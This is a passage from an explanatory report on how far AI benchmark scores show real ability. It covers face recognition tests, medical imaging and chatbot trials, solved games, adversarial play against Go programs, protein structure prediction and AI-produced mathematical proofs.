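Harder pairs also changed the comparison with people. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 deliberately difficult pairs to professional forensic face examiners, students and four algorithms. An algorithm from 2015 that had scored about 99% on Labeled Faces in the Wild did no better than the students, with an AUC of 0.68. The examiners' median was 0.93, and the newest algorithm, from 2017, scored 0.96. Twenty pairs is a small test, but its human baseline was far more demanding than the workers' scores from 2009.

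NIST found a similar pattern in searches of large databases. In its 2018 evaluation, the best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches through a database of 12 million people, compared with about 4% for the best in 2014. In later evaluations, the rate was close to 0.1% for good portrait photographs. A few years after the early scores, then, algorithms did have the ability that people had inferred from them, at least for cooperative subjects in good light. Side views, poor webcam images and photographs taken many years apart still produce more errors.

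The early scores were most misleading for other populations. By one estimate, about 78% of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild are men and 84% are white. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs and found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The rates were generally highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Many algorithms developed in China did not have higher false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data are part of the cause. Women, children and old people also had more false matches.

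The differences were not inevitable, since some of the most accurate search algorithms showed hardly any. NIST now runs its tests continuously and publishes each algorithm's false match rates by age, sex and region of birth, because they still vary widely between products. A buyer can look up an algorithm's results at the threshold and for the kinds of photograph that resemble the intended use. Those results are much closer to Koyejo's certificate than a score on pairs of celebrity photographs is.

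## Does a high score on medical tests show that a system works in care?

Headlines about medical AI often conflate answering exam questions, reading images and improving patient care. People who hear that a system has done one of the first two tend to assume it can do the third, but each task needs its own evidence.

| Intended task | What a study usually measures | What the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
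| Answer an exam question | Share of correct options chosen | A check that the answers depend on the medical content |
| Read an image | Agreement with experts or recorded diagnoses | Images from hospitals that supplied no training data, including poor images |
| Improve a patient's care | Decisions or health with and without the system | A comparison group, preferably randomised, and an outcome that matters to patients |

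### "Radiologist-level" chest X-rays

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported in *CheXNet* that their neural network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They trained it on 98,637 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. They then compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 other images.

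Nobody had an independent record of which of these patients had pneumonia, so the researchers scored each reader, human or machine, by average agreement with the other four. The measure was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of a reader's pneumonia calls that the other reader shared) with recall *R* (the share of the other reader's calls that this reader also made):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

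CheXNet scored 0.435 and the average radiologist 0.387. The difference was statistically significant, though one radiologist scored 0.442. The test showed that the network agreed with this group slightly better than the average radiologist did. A reader can do that by giving answers near the middle of the group's, without being right more often. The radiologists also worked without the patient's history or a side view, which Rajpurkar and colleagues say up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require.

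Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network of the same design on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from these two sources combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's.

The pooled score could be higher than both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH's. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If *p* is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and *q* is the share of all other images that do, then

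$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

In the full dataset *p* is 0.915 and *q* is 0.201, which gives about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images. A network could easily learn a similar rule, since another network they trained identified the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

They also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, it scored higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the hospital cue caused part of the gap. The size of the gap is less certain, because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia images, and networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse there.

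The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case, because developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models this way and found that the models lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. To identify the cues the models relied on, they took the small markers that label left and right on an X-ray and swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

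Testing at an outside hospital doesn't catch every shortcut, though. A network can recognise a patient's sex and position from X-rays at many hospitals, so if either is related to infection at both the original hospital and the outside one, it will help the network at both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend examining what a model relies on as well as testing it elsewhere. Better data collection also helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in one open COVID-19 dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had curated.

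### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, so automatic screening had an obvious use. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a test of Google's system on 25,326 "gradable" images from the national screening programme, so the test left out photographs too poor to grade.

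Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. Its developers designed it to reject poor images, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours. The system also had successes. Beede called one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, "unstoppable" with it.

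Rejected images make accuracy on gradable ones a poor guide to how many cases a programme finds. Let *g* be the share of patients with a gradable image, *s* the system's sensitivity on those images, and *a* the chance that a sick patient with a rejected image goes to the other clinic and gets a diagnosis. If disease is equally common in both groups, the programme finds this share of cases:

$$gs + (1-g)a$$

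With the same model, at *g* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.9, 82% of sick patients get a diagnosis if half of those with rejected images get one elsewhere, and 72% if none do.

A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), had more favourable results. It followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites where the system gave its results immediately. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked each image, and both had a specificity of about 95%. An ungradable image was one reason for referral, so the study dealt with the problem that the earlier test had left out, although it excluded patients whose eyes nobody could photograph. This is strong evidence that the system can read images in working clinics, but *Artificial Intelligence Deployment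 Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, points out that the study does not show whether immediate results make patients more likely to attend their referral.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

The best evidence for an image-reading system in care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that their reading workload was 44% lower.

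Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have caused harm. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so AI support was no worse by the trial's criterion, although the data don't show that it was better. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the extra detections a real benefit because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That seems plausible, but MASAI did not measure deaths or how many of the detected cancers would never have caused symptoms.

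AI support can also affect how well doctors perform without it. In one colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a separate before-and-after study, doctors' unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. Sánchez treats the second result only as a warning sign, since other things may have changed between the two periods.

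### Medical exams without the pictures

Language models that accept images now do well on multiple-choice questions that combine a short case description with a scan or photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) changed such questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* to find out what the scores depend on. The table gives the results for GPT-5, one of six models they tested.

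| Change to the questions | Questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA*, image removed | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM, image removed | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need the image, image removed | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| NEJM, image replaced so that another option is correct | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

A high *JAMA* score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read images. Without images, GPT-5 still scored above the 20% expected from guessing on the 175 questions that need them. Its training data may have included the questions, many of which are public, or the answer options may have contained clues. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, the score without images fell to 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which would be the better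 response in a clinic.

Gu and colleagues treat the last row as evidence that models rely on memorised links between images and answers, but it also shows that GPT-5 was using the images. A model that ignored them would have kept its old answers and scored at most 17%. GPT-5 must have changed its answer correctly on at least a third of the questions. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the replacement images may have been harder to read. Shuffling the options had a similarly modest effect. Without images, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly, and with images its score rose slightly. Newer models tended to do better under the harder conditions, so part of the progress on these benchmarks is real.

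### Members of the public with a chatbot

Knowing the answer is only part of giving advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the other parts with 1,298 people in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2025 preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions a person should consider.

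The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that about 47% of the control group named one if a third of the chatbot users did. The control group and the chatbot users did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

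In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which 34% were correct, and users often failed to pick out the right one. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

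Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) say on their web page that "chatbots still make terrible doctors", which is broader than their result. The participants were acting out common complaints, and the models date from 2024. The study is strong evidence that those chatbots didn't help people assess these scenarios, and that testing the models alone would not have revealed this. It doesn't show how current chatbots perform with people who are actually ill.

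### Clinicians with a language model

Doctors who use a model can also score lower than the model does alone. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. However, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit for students.

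Two studies at Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya, used real patients. Penda's AI Consult tool checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Sharman, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the tool over 39,849 visits. The headline in Kenya was *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025). Fewer diagnostic errors don't necessarily mean that patients recovered better, though a reader might take the headline that way.

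Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied that question with an almost identical tool, 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. They randomised the clinicians because one person could not easily switch between working with and without the tool. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, which may explain why the raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions.

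With the tool, the odds that clinicians wrote down an appropriate diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high, as were the odds for an appropriate treatment plan. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* leads with this result and reports in its subheading that patient outcomes did not differ significantly. The way clinicians used the advice may partly explain the lack of a significant difference for patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians followed only 19.5% in full. Treatment failure was also rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths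 and hospital stays.

Trials also lag behind the models. This one ran from April to July 2025 and used GPT-4o, according to a news report reposted by Stealth Edit Watch. Current models are much stronger. But in both the British and Kenyan studies, much of the model's advice was not reflected in the person's decision, and a better exam score would not by itself change that.

### Exam scores as a first screen

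A defender of medical exams could reply that they are an easy way to reject bad systems without putting patients at risk, and that a pass was never meant to guarantee good care. Medical students take exams before they treat patients on their own, and a model that doesn't know the signs of meningitis cannot help anyone recognise it.

It is reasonable to expect exam scores to predict benefit in care, and researchers could test this by recording the exam scores of many systems and measuring how much better each system's users do than a control group. The exam is useful as a screen if systems with low scores rarely help anyone. It is useful for choosing among high-scoring systems only if their scores also correlate with benefit.

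Bean and colleagues come closest to providing such data. They tested their three models on 236 licensing-exam questions that matched the scenarios. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results on each scenario did not predict which conditions real people would identify.

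That is a serious problem for anyone who treats a high score as a forecast, but it says less about the exam as a screen, because the three models typically passed. Correlations shrink when every system in the sample has a similar score. If the correlation across all systems is *r*, and the spread of scores among those tested is a fraction *u* of the full spread, the correlation one should expect to see is

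$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter. A true correlation of 0.6 would look like 0.22 if the tested systems covered only 30% of the full spread. A proper test would therefore have to include weak models, which is safe as long as the patients are acting. It would also need many more than three systems. Even with 20, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77.

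Some results already suggest that the choice of exam matters. GPT-5 scores 14 points higher than GPT-4o on the NEJM questions, but Gu and colleagues found that it scored slightly lower at writing chest X-ray reports. A badly designed screen could also reject useful systems. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that how often health chatbots appear to misjudge urgency depends partly on the test's format. Researchers would therefore need to follow up some of the systems that failed as well as those that passed.

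## Which problems have an exact standard for being solved?

No exam score marks the point at which medical care would count as "solved". Some games do have such a point. Schaeffer and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, note that superhuman programs for chess, checkers and Scrabble still make mistakes. To solve a game, someone has to find its result when neither side makes any. There are three levels:

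- *Ultra-weakly solved*: people know the result of perfect play, but not a strategy that achieves it.
- *Weakly solved*: they also know a strategy that achieves it from the start of the game.
- *Strongly solved*: they know the result and a strategy for every legal position.

Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board, is ultra-weakly solved. The first player is known to have a winning strategy, but on large boards nobody knows what it is. The game cannot end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy, because an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

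Let *u*(σ, τ) be the average result for a player who uses strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ. The value of the game is the best result that the player can guarantee:

$$v = \max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\; u(\sigma,\tau)$$

A weak solution is a strategy σ* whose worst result, over all possible opponents, equals *v*. Matches and ratings instead measure the average result against the opponents who happened to play.

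The 2007 proof that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw doesn't depend on any opponent, whereas the program Chinook's earlier world title depended partly on who was well enough to play. Chinook lost its first title match against the champion Marion Tinsley by four wins to two. In the 1994 rematch, they drew six games before Tinsley, who had cancer, withdrew, and Chinook became "Man vs. Machine World Champion" (IEEE Spectrum).

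Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, too many to examine one by one. Schaeffer's team worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the search reached those positions. To prove that one side can draw, the team needed only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so it could ignore most positions. The result is a weak solution, which guarantees at least a draw from the start of the game but not a win whenever the opponent's mistakes make one possible.

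Poker is harder to solve because players can't see each other's cards, and a good strategy must include some random choices. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, announced that the two-player game with fixed bet sizes was "essentially weakly solved". Against their strategy, the best possible opponent would win an average of only 0.000986 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per game, according to Wikipedia's *Cepheus (poker bot)*.

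To make "essentially" precise, Bowling and colleagues chose a margin based on a human lifetime of play. Someone who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million games. Playing perfectly against this strategy, that person would win about 60,000 big blinds on average. The standard deviation is about 5 big blinds per game, or about 39,000 over the lifetime, so the perfect opponent would have about a 94% chance of finishing ahead. That is just short of the usual 95% standard for telling skill from luck. An equivalence test requires this kind of margin, and the bound holds against every opponent, not only a sample.

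### Go and a purpose-built opponent

Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, though programs have been stronger than the best professionals since about 2017, when AlphaGo won all three of its games against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of AlphaGo's strongest successors. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

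The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it. Its most effective attack is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring. The same attack worked on other strong Go programs without further training. People can also learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

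These losses are consistent with KataGo's superiority to professionals. Under rules that don't allow draws, one colour must have a winning strategy, so a perfect player who alternated colours would win at least half of all games against anyone. KataGo won less than 3% of its games against this opponent, so its worst-case result is at least 47 percentage points below perfect play. Its record against professionals could not have shown this gap, because none of them had spent millions of games looking for its weaknesses. The average result is the right measure for someone who wants a training partner, but the worst case matters more when opponents can study the system before they play.

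Defences have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network design. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won most of their games, usually with another version of the ring attack.

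### Protein structure at CASP

Protein structure prediction has no equivalent of a perfect strategy, but experiments provide an independent answer for each protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years, the organisers of CASP give entrants the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score for single chains lines up the predicted shape with the measured one. If *P*<sub>d</sub> is the percentage of amino acids within *d* ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured position, then

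$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92. A prediction would get this score if, for example, 80% of its amino acids were within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 90% within 2, and 99% within 4. The organisers informally regarded scores of around 90 as comparable to experimental results, since measured structures contain small errors too. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

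Protein folding has been called solved in the sense that a computer can usually predict the static shape of a single protein chain from its sequence. "The protein folding problem" has often meant more than this, including how a chain reaches its shape. CASP14's main score compared each prediction with one measured structure, so it didn't assess the folding pathway or how the protein moves afterwards. If a protein switches between two shapes, a model could get full marks for predicting one of them. Many proteins also work only in complexes with other molecules, and the score for single chains didn't cover those complexes.

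Later results support the narrow claim. At CASP16 in 2024, the best predictions had the right overall fold for every protein domain (a compact unit within a chain). But the assessors still called predicting complexes an unsolved challenge. More than 30% of the complexes were very difficult, especially antibodies bound to their targets, and a typical group got only about a quarter of these right. One team succeeded on over 60% of the antibody targets with a method that didn't rely mainly on AlphaFold, so progress seems possible. Predictions of RNA structures remained poor when there was no similar structure to copy, and results for molecules with several shapes were mixed.

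### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, a proof settles a statement for every case it covers, including those nobody has tried. Proofs can contain mistakes, so mathematicians increasingly write them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof of a formal statement *F*, then *F* follows from the axioms. To conclude that the intended problem *I* is solved, someone also has to confirm that

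$$F \Rightarrow I$$

Lean can't confirm this when *I* exists only in a person's words. In Schlangen's terms, Lean does the verification, but people have to do the validation.

Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, and they show how much work validation can take. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. Erdős stated some of them unclearly, so Bloom had to choose the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine (2026)). At the end of October 2025, the site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open, meaning that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Solutions can be decades old and hard to find.

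That month Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that the model had found solutions other people had already published. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke later reported more carefully that GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. Finding these results was useful, and the ten problems were solved, though not by GPT-5.

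### Problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean by itself. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among users on Lean Zulip, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that before the proof could count as solving an open problem, someone had to check that the formal statement matched Erdős's idea and that no solution was already in the literature.

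The problem concerns sums of powers. Choose different whole numbers *d*₁, …, *d*<sub>r</sub>, each at least 3, such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{1}{d_i-1}\ge 1$$

For example, 3, 4 and 7 give 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of distinct powers of these numbers. In the version Aristotle proved, the powers include *d*⁰ = 1, once for each number chosen. This makes the proof short. Brown's criterion, a known result, guarantees that every positive whole number is such a sum if the list of powers, in increasing order, starts with 1 and no power is larger than 1 plus the sum of those before it.

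Let *x* be the next power on the list, and let *d*<sub>i</sub> to the power *e*<sub>i</sub> be the first power of *d*<sub>i</sub> not yet used. None of these unused powers is smaller than *x*, so the earlier powers add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{d_i^{\,e_i}-1}{d_i-1}\;\ge\;(x-1)\sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{1}{d_i-1}\;\ge\;x-1$$

which is what the criterion requires. In the harder version, the powers start at *d*¹ or higher, and the chosen numbers have no common factor. Without the 1s, the sum can fall short of what the criterion requires, and the argument breaks down.

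Erdős and three colleagues asked the harder question in a 1996 paper, and Erdős asked the easier one on his own in two 1997 problem collections. Bloom accepted that Aristotle had solved a problem Erdős posed, but noted that it had apparently made no progress on the original. He also speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the question in 1997. In a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Terence Tao similarly attributed the easy solution to a key hypothesis that Erdős had left out. The Lean proof was correct either way. The disagreement was about which question Erdős had meant, which affects how impressive the result is.

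### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Problem 124 was not the only such case. In early 2026, Google DeepMind reported on a project that ran a Gemini-based system on about 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Graders found 137 of 200 candidate solutions fundamentally flawed and the other 63 technically correct, but most of the 63 answered a trivial or misread version of the question. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the project counted only 13 problems as addressed, five with solutions that seemed new and eight with solutions already in the literature. Joseph Myers, another contributor to Lean Zulip (2026), observed that formal checking could have separated the 63 from the 137. It would have helped much less in deciding which of the 63 proved something interesting.

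Problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another, had a better outcome. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that an AI first settled one reading of a vague statement, though no one was sure it was the intended one. According to *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026), the accepted solution answers a stronger version that mathematicians took to capture the intended question. A forum member who had often found earlier solutions to supposedly new results looked for one here and found none. Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that people recognised as solved by AI alone, with no known earlier solution. By mid-2026, a community register listed 57 problems with largely autonomous AI results and no comparable earlier work, and another 24 where someone later found such work.

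Benchmark designers can also settle a problem's wording in advance. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 open problems, stated each in Lean, and asked AI systems to prove or disprove them. Where Erdős's wording could be read as several different questions, they chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. This procedure still relies on Bloom's judgement about what Erdős meant, but Bloom made it before seeing any solutions.

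A problem's exact statement can be narrower than its popular name suggests. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Under the official description, a proof of any one of four statements is enough. AI has now proved one of them, that a fluid's motion can break down under a smooth outside force. This meets the terms of the prize problem but doesn't show whether the motion can break down without such a force.

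### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is a declaration that holds in full. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true", each with at most three parts, and all of them must hold together. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ ways to assign true and false. Cleverer algorithms than trying them all had long existed, but their running times still grew exponentially in *n*. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable:

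$$\text{there is an } \varepsilon>0 \text{ such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time } O(2^{\varepsilon n})$$

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm with a running time of

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The fraction log log *n*/√log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2<sup>εn</sup> for every ε, however small. This is exactly what it takes to refute the hypothesis. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a bolder claim about formulas with longer conditions, implies the original one, so it is false too.

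The result came with a Lean proof. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* compares the formal statement with the intended one and finds that it correctly expresses the result, for a slightly slower running time that still refutes the hypothesis. Anthropic had independently concluded that the hypothesis is false. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on 16 October with no human input, and that paper has its own Lean proof.

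OpenAI described its own manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. People then simplified the argument. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recommends an exposition by Ryan O'Donnell, who gave up some speed to make the proof easier to follow. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). They used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. These proofs add little to the certainty that Lean already provided, but they help people understand why the hypothesis fails.

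### What the refutation leaves open

P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can solve a problem in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the input's length) whenever it can check the problem's solutions in polynomial time. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check this quickly, so P equals NP if and only if 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. Each claim in the table implies the one below it, so refuting the first does not refute the others.

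| Claim about 3-SAT with *n* variables | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| For some ε > 0, no algorithm takes time 2<sup>εn</sup> (Exponential Time Hypothesis) | False |
| For every ε > 0, no algorithm takes time 2 to the power *n*<sup>1−ε</sup> (Satisfiability Hypothesis) | Open |
| No algorithm takes polynomial time (P ≠ NP) | Open |

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, prove that the middle claim is equivalent to a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. They use this result to answer a *WIRED* headline about decades of research becoming "irrelevant". Hundreds of papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that other problems need a certain amount of time. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results survive, with slightly weaker bounds, if the Stearns-Hunt hypothesis is true. For example, one problem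 is to find a route that visits every point of a flat network exactly once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out any algorithm for it whose exponent grows more slowly than √*n*, while the Stearns-Hunt hypothesis rules out exponents of *n*<sup>1/2−ε</sup> for every ε above zero.

Some other problems do inherit the faster algorithm. One is Independent Set, which asks for a large group of points in a network with no direct links between them. But the travelling salesman problem gains nothing, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution must form a connected network. A natural translation of these uses about *n* log *n* variables. Putting that number into the new running time gives an exponent of roughly

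$$\frac{n\log n\cdot\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}} = n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$$

This is larger than *n*, so the algorithm would be slower than trying all 2ⁿ possibilities.

The refutation also doesn't make 3-SAT any easier in practice. Szeider calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses (conditions). *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) improves Anthropic's method and estimates that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would overtake the best earlier algorithms at about 2<sup>420</sup> clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he expects no version will ever beat the programs engineers already use for such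 problems.

A proof about P and NP could leave a similar gap between the formal result and what computers can do in practice. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow notes that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use. P might also differ from NP while existing software works well on the cases people care about. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that people once thought the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, was out of reach.

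## Can a benchmark measure an ability as broad as reasoning or software engineering?

Many benchmarks are presented as measures of reasoning or software engineering, but nobody has stated exactly what it means to reason well or to be a good software engineer, and both abilities cover more situations than anyone could list. A mathematical conjecture, by contrast, has an exact statement, so people can check whether a proof settles it.

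### The argument against general benchmarks

Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that no dataset can measure a general ability such as "language understanding". Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a last door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that general benchmarks rest on the same mistake of treating a limited collection as complete, and that adding more tasks would not correct it.

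One of their two main examples is GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, whose makers presented it as a test of general language understanding. The makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licences and file formats. No theory of language guided the choice, so the tasks don't systematically cover the skills involved in understanding language, and they leave out how context changes what a speaker means.

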